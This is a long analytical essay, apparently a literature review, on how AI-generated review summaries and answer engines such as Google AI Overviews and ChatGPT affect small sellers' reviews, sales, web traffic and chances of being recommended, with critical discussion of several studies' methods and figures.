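Suppose a two-star hotel used to receive 120 reviews a year, 12 of them strongly negative, including four that mentioned damp rooms. If the changes that Cheng and colleagues measured lasted a full year, it would receive about 93 reviews, about seven of them strongly negative, including two or three that mentioned damp. The next summary would be less likely to mention damp, even if the rooms were just as damp as before. If the missing complaints come from guests who read about the damp and stayed away, the warning worked, but later summaries may drop it as a result. If they come from guests who slept badly and wrote nothing, the summary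 has lost evidence of a problem that still affects people. The measurements cover only three months, too short a period to show whether a more favourable summary reduces complaints again.

A rating gain of 0.056 points is probably worth less to an honest small hotel than the reviews it loses, given the link Hollenbeck found between independent hotels' reviews and their revenue. Having fewer reviews also slows a hotel's recovery after it fixes a problem such as damp, because it needs new guests to report the improvement. At four reviews a month, a guesthouse would collect 30 new ones in seven and a half months. With 22% fewer reviews a month, it would take more than nine and a half.

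On Amazon, the risk to an honest seller depends largely on price. A workshop selling a $150 stove has few competitors who buy reviews, if the price check is right, but a maker of $20 tent lanterns may have many. The lantern maker's customers will praise different things in their own words, so its strengths are less likely to become keywords than the claims repeated in a rival's bought reviews. It may not get a summary. In the April draft, Zhai and Ching count 14,479 products with a summary among 16,851. The others included products whose reviews did not have enough in common, and a rival could get a summary sooner by buying reviews.

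The lantern maker could ask every customer how long the battery lasted, without asking for praise. Many answers to the same question would be more likely to produce a keyword, but if the battery is poor, the keyword will carry a minus sign. Amazon could reduce the bias by counting near-identical reviews only once, although this would also discount honest buyers who agree. Zhai and Ching expect more accurate software of the present kind to make the bias worse, because it would be better at finding the phrases that fake reviews share.

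## Whether summaries change what people buy

A summary that overstates a stove's faults harms the workshop that makes it only if buyers act on the summary. Zhai and Ching linked fake reviews to changes in sales rank, which suggests that buyers do, but experiments that randomly choose who sees a summary can test this more directly. Nearly all the available studies concern review summaries on shopping and travel sites, not answers drawn from the open web.

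### What people read first

In the placement experiment by Wang and colleagues, 278 adults in the United States imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They read each product's Amazon description, then either a review summary or four customer reviews, and finally the other. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers had rewritten real Amazon summaries so that the judgements in each were either all favourable or all unfavourable. The reviews sometimes agreed with the summary and sometimes contradicted it.

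On average, a summary moved opinions of the product about 0.6 points in the direction the summary leaned. The table gives the researchers' estimates for a person whose previous rating was average.

| When the person saw the summary | Effect of a positive summary | Effect of a negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| After the reviews | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Negative summaries had much larger effects than positive ones, especially when they came first. This may be partly due to the initial rating. If the seller's description had already persuaded someone to give the camera four out of five, a positive summary could add only one point, while a negative one could remove three.

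Reviews moved opinions about equally whether people read them first or second. When the two sources conflicted, reading the reviews changed 77% of ratings, and reading the summary changed 54%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on the first source they read and that only reviews can displace that anchor. However, their test measured how far ratings moved at each step, not how close the final rating stayed to the first source. Their results are better evidence that a summary adds little once people have read reviews than that an early summary has a lasting effect on people who go on to read reviews. Amazon shows the summary first, so shoppers who stop there don't see the reviews that might change their minds.

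People also seemed to underestimate how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it moved their rating more than the reviews did in about 28%. The question was about helpfulness, so some people may have noticed the summary's influence and still considered it unhelpful.

Participants in this experiment spent no money and were buying for an imaginary friend, which removed much of their reason to be careful. The summaries were also more one-sided than Amazon's usually are. Seeing star ratings might have made participants doubt a wholly negative summary of a popular camera, but the experiment didn't show any. Buyers can judge all four types of product fairly well before paying, so people might respond differently to a summary of a hotel or a novel.

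### When a summary changes the tone of a review

Summaries on real sites seldom differ from the reviews as much as the rewritten ones in that experiment. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' own summaries differ from the reviews. Six language models summarised 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics, one at a time, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, classed each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The class changed for 14.5% to 34.5% of reviews, depending on the model.

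UC San Diego's news article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. But that average also includes summaries of news interviews, where changes were more common. For product reviews alone, the average across the six models is about 22%.

Even that figure may be too high, because GPT-4o-mini was right only 92% of the time when the researchers checked it against reviewers' star ratings. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time even if every summary were faithful. The mistakes are probably related, since an ambiguous review tends to have an ambiguous summary, so labelling errors should account for less than 15%. In one published example, a reviewer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpaper but complained about its storage, speakers and battery and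 said they were returning it. GPT-4o-mini classed the review as neutral and its summary, which ends with the return, as negative, though many readers would call the summary fair.

An earlier draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports how the sentiment changed for four of the models. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of summaries presented a neutral or negative review as positive.

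Alessa and colleagues then had 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or summaries that misrepresented those reviews as positive. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the reviews. The university's article says summary readers were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

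The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they would buy. It used the most extreme distortions the researchers could find, so the 32-point gap does not apply to summaries in general. A summary that plays down a reviewer's enthusiasm, the more common error, might well reduce purchases. No group read faithful summaries, so some of the effect could come from reading a short text instead of a long one. The models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and small open-weight models, are well behind those now in use. A shop's summary also combines many reviews, so misreading any one of them might have less effect.

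### Purchases on Trip.com and Amazon

The Trip.com experiment, by a different team also named Wang and colleagues, tested a summary feature on people choosing real hotels. Users bought more often when they had the feature. They also looked at more hotels, so they did not simply accept the first one with a good summary. But they read fewer detailed reviews, which were the best source for correcting a false first impression in the placement experiment, so they had fewer chances to correct one.

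Style also mattered on Trip.com, where users preferred summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read. Orders rose most when a summary did more than repeat the human reviews. Such a summary might bring together points that a traveller would not have found among hundreds of reviews, or it might add something that no guest wrote. A rise in orders would not show which of these had happened.

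The Amazon panel study by Wang and Wang covers 3,781 products of many kinds, but summaries were not assigned to them at random. Estimated sales, based on sales ranks, rose by about 16% more for products that gained a summary than for the others. The estimate fell to about 13% when they compared only products that had been similar beforehand. Clicks on the product pages did not change, which suggests that sales rose because a larger share of visitors bought.

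The increase was about 18% for goods that buyers can judge before buying and 10% for goods they can judge only by using them. Wang and Wang suggest that summaries can convey standard features well but are less informative about matters of taste. The increase was also larger for products with higher average ratings and for those whose ratings varied more.

Sales of products with and without summaries had moved together before Amazon announced the feature in August 2023, so it is less likely that sales of the products with summaries were already growing faster. Another change that autumn could still have favoured the kinds of products whose reviews had enough in common to summarise.

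### The effect of an "AI-Generated" label

Some buyers may react to knowing that a machine wrote the summary, whatever it contains. China has required labels on machine-made content since September 2025, so sites there cannot always omit this information. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, tested labels on a car-sales platform in Asia where the average car cost about $62,000. From November 2024 to August 2025, they randomly divided 152,634 users into seven roughly equal groups. One group saw no summary. The other six saw either a balanced summary of strengths and weaknesses or one that listed only strengths, with an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label.

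| Summary on the car's page | Requests for a dealer consultation | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Balanced, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Balanced, human label | 1,709 | 97 |
| Balanced, AI label | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only, human label | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 1,768 | 87 |

An unlabelled balanced summary made little difference, and the gap between 60 and 70 purchases could easily be due to chance. When the same kind of summary had an AI label, consultation requests per user rose by about a fifth, but purchases fell by almost half. That fall is too large to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain because there were only 38 purchases in the group.

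Choi and colleagues think buyers assume the AI has processed many reviews, which makes both the strengths and the weaknesses in its summary more believable. They suggest that the strengths persuade people to talk to a dealer, but the weaknesses matter more when people are about to spend $62,000. In support, they found that the label had stronger effects in both directions for cars with more reviews and higher ratings. These patterns fit the explanation but do not show what buyers were thinking. People may also scrutinise a car purchase in ways they would not scrutinise a $20 lantern.

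In three experiments by Jia, Chi and Chi (2024), 764 people read hotel summaries in imagined booking situations. Readers trusted summaries more when they believed a person had written them, and that trust raised their intention to book. When the reviews were negative, the source made no significant difference to booking intentions. This partly disagrees with the car experiment, where the AI label did the most damage when a summary included weaknesses. The hotel experiments measured stated intentions, while the car experiment measured behavior. The choice of measure can matter a great deal, since a researcher who had counted only consultation requests in the car experiment would have concluded that the AI label helped sellers.

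### Experiments that found little benefit

Zhang's Princeton University thesis, *AI Summarization and Customer Decision-Making in E-Commerce* (2026), tested whether summaries help shoppers make better and faster decisions. Participants estimated product prices and made simulated purchases, with and without summaries. If a summary helps someone understand how good a product is, their estimate should be closer to the real price.

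Guesses were slightly more accurate with summaries, but the difference was not statistically significant. Summaries also did not significantly reduce the time people took. Participants who were negative about AI took longer with a summary, perhaps because they checked it. Those who were positive about AI bought significantly less often with one. Zhang regards this as a challenge to studies that report higher sales.

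A small experiment can miss a modest effect, so an insignificant result does not show that summaries have no effect. The price test also measures only part of what a buyer needs to know. Someone can guess the price of a stove exactly and still not know whether it will fit their pan. The lower purchasing rate is harder to dismiss, but the purchases were simulated, so participants spent no money, and the thesis used a language model to classify participants' attitudes to AI from what they wrote about it.

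*The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* (2025), by contrast, used data from two Chinese bargain-listing sites and found that summaries made shoppers decide faster and hesitate less. The AI search tool in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment also made people faster. Bargain hunters may want only a quick reason to buy, whereas experiment participants who have to estimate a price have a reason to read the whole page.

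### Why higher sales do not show better choices

In the car experiment, the summaries that left out the cars' weaknesses led to the most sales. A site that judged its summaries by sales alone would therefore end up publishing praise. Purchases rise both when a summary helps people find something that suits them and when it hides a reason not to buy.

In the invented example below, 100 people look at a stove that would suit 50 of them. A decision is wrong if someone buys the stove and it does not suit them, or if someone it would suit does not buy it. The last column assumes that all buyers the stove does not suit return it.

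| What they read | Suited people who buy | Unsuited people who buy | Sales | Wrong decisions | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 30 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| Accurate summary | 40 | 5 | 45 | 15 | 11% |
| Flattering summary | 40 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 43% |
| Harsh summary | 15 | 0 | 15 | 35 | 0% |

The flattering summary produces the most sales and the worst decisions. Return rates would reveal those bad decisions, but they would make the harsh summary look perfect, because the 35 people who would have liked the stove but did not buy it have nothing to return. These missed purchases matter most to a small producer with a false complaint in its summary, and neither returns nor customer ratings reveal them.

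The retail experiments by Fang and colleagues did not test review summaries, but they tracked returns and ratings, which did not worsen and in some cases improved. Sales rose because more people bought, while spending per buyer stayed about the same. This is some evidence against the flattering case, though it is weaker for cheap goods. Buyers in the product-description experiment spent about $12 on average, and many people will keep a disappointing purchase at that price because returning it to a foreign seller is too much trouble. The researchers also say they cannot separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive wording.

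Later satisfaction is a better measure for hotels, since guests can't return a stay. Online ratings are an unreliable guide to satisfaction because unhappy guests may stop posting, which could explain why Cheng and colleagues found that ratings rose after Tripadvisor added summaries. Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, found that summaries brought in more reviews and left ratings unchanged, so the two sets of results conflict on whether people write more or less. A site could avoid depending on who chooses to post by sending every guest the same short survey, with a small reward for answering.

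Testing what buyers believe would catch errors earlier. A researcher could ask shoppers, just before they pay, whether the stove burns petrol and whether it is safe indoors, and compare their answers with the manual. To find missed purchases, the researcher could ask the same questions of people who decided against the stove, then show them the full reviews and ask whether they wanted to change their minds. Because the pairs of cars in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment had right answers, the study could show both faster decisions and a harmful error that sales records alone could not have revealed.

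### Small sellers and large ones

None of the review-summary results described here directly compares small sellers with large ones. The closest evidence comes from the Amazon panel, where the effect of a summary depended on how many new reviews a product had received that month. Wang and Wang estimate that a summary raised sales by about 38% for a product with no new reviews and by about 7% for one with 390. The effect rose again among products with several thousand. They explain the low point by suggesting that people in the middle range still try to read the reviews and notice where the summary disagrees with them, whereas people facing more reviews give up and rely on the summary.

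That is only tentative evidence that summaries help little-known products. A slow-selling item may come from a very large company. Dividing products by the number of new reviews they received after the summary appeared can also distort the estimate, because new reviews are partly a result of sales. A product that sold more because of its summary would tend to collect more reviews and move into a different group.

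Fang and colleagues' comparison of sellers by size was inconclusive, but differences among buyers were clearer, with larger gains for newer and less active customers.

The smallest sellers may have no summary. Booking.com's vice-president of product told PhocusWire that the company concentrates on properties with at least 15 written reviews from the past three years. Google Maps shows no summary if it cannot find a consistent theme. A guesthouse that gets four written reviews a year would have only 12 over Booking.com's three-year period. Without a summary, the guesthouse is protected from a bad one, but travelers have to read its individual reviews, which takes longer than reading a summary for another hotel.

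In theory, the effect on small sellers depends on how much buyers trust the summaries. In *How AI-Generated Summaries of Reviews are Reshaping E-Commerce With Competing Retailers?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) modelled two effects: summaries save people reading time and help them tell which products to avoid. These effects push competition between retailers in opposite directions. Summaries can widen the lead of retailers that already have strong reputations when trust is high, but may narrow it when trust is low. The car experiment suggests that even a label can change how people treat a summary, so the outcome might vary between sites.

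### New sales or moved sales

It also matters to small producers whether summaries increase total purchases or only shift them between makers. Someone who needs a stove will usually buy only one, so if a summary brings the workshop a customer, another maker probably loses a sale.

Sales ranks cannot show whether summaries increase total sales, because one product can move up only if another moves down. If two lanterns each sell 100 a month, and seven buyers switch to one of them after Amazon adds a summary to it, that lantern will sell 107 and the other 93. It will sell 15% more than the other, but the total will still be 200. Wang and Wang's comparison could therefore show an effect of about the size they found even if nobody had bought anything extra. In practice, the buyers might switch from many other products, including some outside the sample, which would make the distortion smaller.

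Experiments that randomly assign shoppers and total what each one spends can show whether extra spending on one product merely came from another on the same site. Fang and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, so the extra spending they found was not just a shift between products on the platform, though it may have come from other shops. Higher purchase rates on Trip.com may likewise reflect bookings taken from other sites, because most people who book a hotel room have already decided to travel. Fang and colleagues also calculate that buyers with the new tools made up less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers. Prices stayed fixed during the tests, but sellers might change them if every shopper had the tools.

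In Li and colleagues' model, if buyers trust summaries completely and summaries cost a moderate amount to provide, society as a whole gains, but buyers may end up worse off because retailers raise their prices.

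## What happens to visits and sales when the answer replaces the click

Review summaries reach people who are already on a shop's site, while a Google AI Overview appears on the results page and may answer their question before they visit any site. A small producer may lose a sale when someone doesn't visit, or may lose nothing if that person buys the product elsewhere or was never going to buy it. Researchers have measured the lost visits much better than the lost sales.

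### An experiment that hid overviews

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension did not change Google's pages for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search.

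The extension also recorded which searches would have shown an overview, so the researchers could compare those searches with and without one. PPC Land reports the figures from the June 2026 revision of the paper. People made 0.37 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid results) per search when an overview appeared and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The revision gives the drop as 39.8%. Zero-click searches, after which the user visits no result, made up 73% of searches with a visible overview and 54% of those with a hidden one. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the groups differed only in whether they saw overviews.

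Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. The first result below them lost the most clicks. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. But Google decides where to place each overview, so searches with one at the top may differ in other ways from searches with one further down, and moving an overview down the page might not bring the clicks back.

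Ad clicks did not change, but people made only about two per 100 searches, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Satisfaction with Google averaged about four out of five in both groups, and over 95% of people noticed no change to their results or were unsure. Agarwal told the podcaster Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people may forget a small convenience by the end of two weeks. The survey could detect a large change, since people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower, even though those who disliked it most had probably dropped out.

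After two weeks, the researchers swapped the two main groups among people who kept the extension and found similar results. The experiment covers only searches on desktop computers, not phones.

The April 2026 draft gives enough detail to work out the total loss. Overviews appeared on 42% of searches and cut clicks on those searches from 0.61 to 0.38. Out of 1,000 searches, that makes

420 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 97 fewer clicks

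The other 580 searches produced about 365 clicks, so the total fell from roughly 620 to 525, about 16%. The loss is about 103 clicks using the rounded figures in the June revision. Google has suggested that overviews lead people to search more, which could offset the loss, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches.

### Wikipedia's visitors and a browsing panel

Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but did not do so in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this difference to study Wikipedia. It compared search-engine visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. By the end of 2024, English articles had lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German ones and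 4.82% relative to the French. The paper estimates the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

These percentages are much smaller than 39.8%, partly because they average over all search visits, including the many with no overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss occurred there, American search visits fell by about 13%, which is not far from the 16% calculated above. The true American figure may be lower, because Google extended overviews to other countries during 2024. The estimate also depends on the comparison. English articles lost 16.5% when measured against Japanese ones over a shorter period.

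Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI overview and on 15% of visits to those without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages with one. Google says these links can bring sites visitors, but they replaced little of the missing traffic. The cited links did somewhat better in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where they received about 8% of all clicks.

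Overviews did not appear at random in the panel's searches. The searches that trigger them may be mostly for simple facts, which need no further reading. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the length and wording of each search and for personal habits, but these are imperfect guides to what someone wanted to know. The researchers also re-collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after some of the searches, so a panel member may have seen a different page. They counted a click only if the next page a person opened matched one of the re-collected links, which may help explain why their click rates are much lower than Agarwal and Sen's.

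### Why estimates of how often overviews appear differ

The total loss depends on how often Google shows an overview, and published estimates range from about one search in seven to two in three.

| Study | Searches examined | Period | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday searches by 900 American adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Everyday searches by 770 American desktop users | January–February 2026 | 41% |
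| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Aral and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and Sen | Queries chosen by researchers | Published in 2026 | 67% |

Google showed overviews more often over time, which probably accounts for much of the rise from 18% to 41% in everyday searches. Xu and colleagues found the lowest share even though they collected their data after Agarwal and Sen, so timing cannot explain it. Xu's team used trending queries, few of which were questions, and questions trigger overviews far more often than other queries do. At the rates Xu's team found for questions and other queries, 57% of searches would have to be questions for overviews to appear in 41% of all searches. Everyday searches probably include a smaller share of questions than that, so other differences between the sets of searches must matter too.

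None of these shares applies directly to searches for a small workshop's stove. Most buyers may see an overview if they ask which stove stays lit in wind, but few may see one if most of them search for the stove by name.

### Visits that leave no trace of the answer

Chatbots send fewer people to other sites than Google does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited an outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison overstates Google's lead, because many people use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter. When people used ChatGPT while browsing particular brands' sites, they visited an outside website after 9.5% of sessions.

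ChatGPT can also reduce visits indirectly, by replacing searches on Google. Households that became regular users searched more at first, but after 20 to 30 weeks their use of conventional search engines had fallen by about 39% of its earlier level, compared with households that had not yet started. Other changes in their lives, such as the end of a job hunt, could have affected their searching over the same months. A firmer test came on 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Among existing users, Shi and colleagues found no clear overall change in conventional searching afterwards, but they found weak statistical evidence that conventional search sent fewer people to brands' own sites.

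Counts of link clicks miss many of the visits that chatbots prompt. Iannelli and Ai tracked what shoppers did after a chatbot's recommendation and found that only 11 of every 100 subsequent visits to the store came through the chatbot's link, while another 54 followed a web search. When a search came just before someone's first visit, it included the recommended product's name 28% of the time, compared with 1% in earlier weeks. The shop's records would show these visits as coming from Google.

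Some of these people would have gone to the store anyway. Of the visits above each person's usual number, about one in five came through the link, so a shop that recorded 10 visits from chatbots would have gained about 50 in total. But the panel covered twenty large retailers, and a buyer who types in a product name half remembered from a chat may find it harder to reach a little-known workshop.

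Clicks that an AI Overview prevents might return through later searches. Someone could read about a stove in an overview, close the page and later search for the stove by name. If so, people who saw overviews should have clicked more on their other searches. In the April draft, they clicked about one time fewer per person on those searches over two weeks. But the estimate is so imprecise that later searches could still have recovered most of the seven or eight clicks each person lost, and it leaves out people who typed a shop's address directly.

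### Whether visitors from answer engines buy

Losing visitors would matter less to a producer if those who still came bought more. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) compared visitors from different sources at 973 online shops. Between February and August 2025, visitors from organic search were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, after adjusting for differences between shops, devices and months. The gap was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses. Visitors from ChatGPT were much more likely to buy than visitors from social media ads.

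Across all the shops, without adjustments, a visit from ChatGPT brought in about $1.47, compared with about $1.82 for a visit from organic search. ChatGPT's visitors became more likely to buy as the year went on, but they spent less per order. ChatGPT referrals performed best at sites selling complex products, such as vehicles and financial services, where these visitors bought more often than those from organic search. Kaiser and Schulze classed sports sites as selling simple products, so a shop selling camping stoves might see less benefit.

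Newer figures from Adobe, which sells software for analysing website traffic, are more favourable. Chain Store Age reports that visitors from AI sources to American retail sites were 38% less likely to buy than other visitors in March 2025, but 42% more likely in March 2026. Adobe found that they were already more likely to buy during the 2025 holiday season, by 54% on Thanksgiving and 38% on Black Friday. In July 2026, according to Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds*, visitors from AI sources added items to their carts at a 28% higher rate than others.

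The two sets of figures mostly cover different periods, and in both, AI visitors seem to do poorly in early 2025. Adobe compares AI visitors with all other visitors, including those from paid search and email, while Kaiser and Schulze compare them with each source separately. If organic search brings better customers than the average source, AI visitors could beat Adobe's average without beating organic search. By the spring of 2026, a shop could reasonably expect a visitor from a chatbot to be at least as ready to buy as its typical visitor.

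Such visitors were still rare, with ChatGPT's links supplying less than 0.2% of visits in Kaiser and Schulze's data. Adobe reports that visits from AI sources rose 62% in the year to July 2026, and at that rate the share would reach about 0.3%. Even counting visits that bypass the link, these visitors are too few for their higher purchase rate to add much to total sales.

None of these figures is specific to small shops. The shops in Kaiser and Schulze's data took in about $470,000 a week on average, and Adobe's published figures do not separate small retailers from large ones. Nobody has yet compared the sales of small online shops with and without answer engines, so the effect on a workshop's income can only be inferred.

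### Were the lost clicks the least likely to buy?

Google responds to complaints about lost traffic by saying that overviews mainly remove clicks of little value. Its head of search has described the remaining clicks as higher in quality. If this is right, a producer could lose two in five visitors but few sales.

The share of visitors who buy can rise even as sales fall. Suppose 1,000 people used to visit a stove shop from search, and 20 of them bought something. If 400 of them now get what they need from an AI overview and don't click, including two of the buyers, the shop has 600 visitors and 18 sales. Its purchase rate has risen from 2% to 3%, but its sales have fallen by 10%.

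The loss depends on how often the missing visitors would have bought. Let *L* be the share of visits lost, and let *k* be the missing visitors' rate of purchase divided by the remaining visitors' rate. If none of them buys from the shop by another route, the share of sales lost is

*Lk* / (*Lk* + 1 − *L*)

With *L* at 39.8%, the shop loses about 40% of its sales from searches that show an overview if the missing visitors were as likely to buy as the rest. It loses about 25% if they were half as likely, and about 6% if they were a tenth as likely.

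No study has measured *k*, but Agarwal and Sen's revised paper offers evidence on both sides. Overviews clearly reduced clicks from informational searches (those for facts), which made up 71% of the total. The researchers detected no effect on transactional searches (those made to buy or do something) or navigational searches (those made to reach a particular site). This pattern fits Google's account, as does the unchanged number of clicks on advertisements. But transactional searches made up only 12% of the sample, too few to rule out a moderate loss.

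The behaviour of the visitors who did click suggests that overviews did not remove mostly idle clicks. People who saw overviews and people who never saw one were about equally likely to go back to Google or to leave a site within ten seconds, and they stayed on sites for about as long. If overviews had removed mostly idle clicks, the group that never saw one should have included more visitors who left at once. These measures are only a rough guide to buying, since someone can spend ten minutes on an article without wanting to buy anything, and most of the sites were probably not shops.

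Google's reply seems most convincing for well-known brands, because people can search for a famous stove by name, and overviews seem to take few clicks from searches like that. A buyer who has never heard of the workshop is more likely to find it by asking which stoves work in wind, a question that counts as informational even though it may lead to a purchase. The lost clicks may therefore include many from potential customers who are new to the workshop. An overview that names the workshop's stove could make up for this by sending people to look for it, while one that names only its rivals would make the loss worse.

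### What evidence about publishers can tell producers

Most of the public argument about lost clicks concerns publishers. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's visits from organic search fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. It also reports that as much as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a website. Answer engines did not cause all of this. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of the searches that would have shown an overview ended without a click even when the overview was hidden, and part of the fall in Business Insider's search traffic came before Google launched overviews.

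This evidence is an imperfect guide for a firm that sells stoves, for two reasons. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to all kinds of outside sites, including shops, but recorded no purchases, and Wikipedia sells nothing. The value of a visit also varies by site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher funded by advertising earns about $9 to $31 per 1,000 page views, so each lost visit costs it between one and three cents. The average organic search visit in Kaiser and Schulze's data brought in about $1.82, before the cost of the goods. A shop can therefore lose far more than a publisher from a missed visit, but it loses nothing if the person orders from it later or never wanted a stove, while the publisher loses the advertising revenue in either case.

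Publishers' losses can also hurt small producers indirectly. The Planet D, a travel blog, lost half its traffic in 2024, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A guesthouse that few people have written about may depend on one such blog for its reputation. If that blog closes or stops reviewing, both buyers and answer engines lose a source of information about the guesthouse. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn of this kind of loop, in which answers reduce the incentive to produce their source material. They did not test whether it has begun.

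### What a producer loses besides the sale

A visit gives the producer a chance to correct what the buyer has just read. Suppose an overview wrongly says that the workshop's stove goes out in wind, and the first result below it is the workshop's own page, which describes the redesigned burner. In the April draft, the first result received 12 clicks per 100 searches when an overview appeared at the top of the page and 23 when the extension hid it. At those rates, only about 12 of every 100 searches that show the false statement lead to the correction. Someone keen on the stove may be more likely than the average searcher to check, but the overview gives them a reason to lose interest before they do.

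The producer also learns less about its customers. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits help publishers learn what their audience wants and build a direct relationship with it, and much the same is true of a workshop. It can learn from a visitor who emails to ask whether the stove takes a certain fuel, signs up for news of the next model, or leaves after reading the safety page. If the users whom ChatGPT misled about Soundslice had lost interest instead of visiting the site, the company would have had nothing to investigate.

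The producer can lose some of this contact even when it makes the sale. If an answer sends the buyer to a large retailer that stocks the stove, the workshop still sells one, but the retailer usually keeps part of the price and holds the customer's address. If the workshop later finds that a batch of valves leaks, it has to ask the retailer to warn the buyers.

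## Which producers get recommended

An AI answer to "Which camping stove works best in wind?" usually lists a handful of stoves. A page of search results also favours the first few entries, but it has about ten links, some to articles that compare many products, and there is a second page. A patient buyer might still find a stove that ranks low in search results, but not one that the AI answer leaves out.

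Being left out of an answer can harm a producer unknown to buyers more than being described badly. In Iannelli and Ai's panel, people were about 100 times as likely as usual to view a product in the day after a chatbot named it. Suppose an answer names an unknown workshop's stove but wrongly calls it heavy, which puts off nine in ten potential viewers. The stove would still get about ten times as many views as if the answer had left it out. A firm with an established following has more to fear from a false description than from being left out.

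AI answer engines often leave producers out of their recommendations. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars that Google showed in two areas of Bali, then put 96 requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity over a week. In 2,208 answers, the four engines never recommended 85.6% of the venues, including 72.6% of those with at least 50 ratings. Norly, the firm that funded the study, has a commercial interest in the subject.

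However, any short list leaves out most of a large market. The 96 requests were different wordings of eight needs, such as a café to work in or a restaurant for a date, in each of the two areas. Ten search results for each of those 16 combinations would show at most 160 venues. Together, the engines named more than that, partly because their answers changed between runs. The recommendations were also spread across many venues. The most recommended café received 1.9% of them, and the top 25 venues received 28.5%.

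### How a product drops out

An answer engine may fail to recommend the workshop's stove for any of four reasons. The model's training data may contain too little about the stove for the model to recall it. The engine's searches may miss every page about it. The engine may find such a page but not use it. The model may also be given information about the stove and still recommend another one.

A model's memory matters even when an engine searches the web, because the model writes the searches. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) recorded the first search that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for each question, before it had seen any results. Among travel brands named in its answers, 45% of the most popular were already in that first search, compared with 7% of the least popular. For insurance brands, the figures were 8% and 1%.

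Answer engines can also mention a famous brand without support from their search results. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, tracked answers to 651 questions about American home internet service for 90 days, then repeated the questions to see which pages the engines retrieved. Every page that ChatGPT cited came from its own search, but 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. In a second market, made up of small business-software firms, the models had little information about the brands, and a firm held a stable place in the answers only when the search found evidence about it.

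*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured how often GPT and Gemini named a particular brand when answering questions that did not mention it. The 34,960 observations come from customers of Aiso, a company that tracks brands in AI answers.

| What the engine did | Brand named by GPT | Brand named by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither searched for the brand by name nor showed its website as a source | 2.8% | 3.8% |
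| Cited the brand's website without searching for the brand by name | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| Did both | 91.4% | 100% |

The pattern held when the same question was repeated, so differences in how well questions suit a brand do not fully explain it. It still does not prove that a citation causes a recommendation, because a model may select a brand first and then look up the brand's website to support that choice.

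ChatGPT answers some questions without searching the web, which gives an unknown producer no chance of being found. Among 80 real requests that Tannenbaum examined, it searched for 18 of the 23 with a commercial purpose but only 2 of the 55 that asked for information. Someone who asks how to cook in a strong wind may therefore get an answer based only on the model's training data, including any stoves it names.

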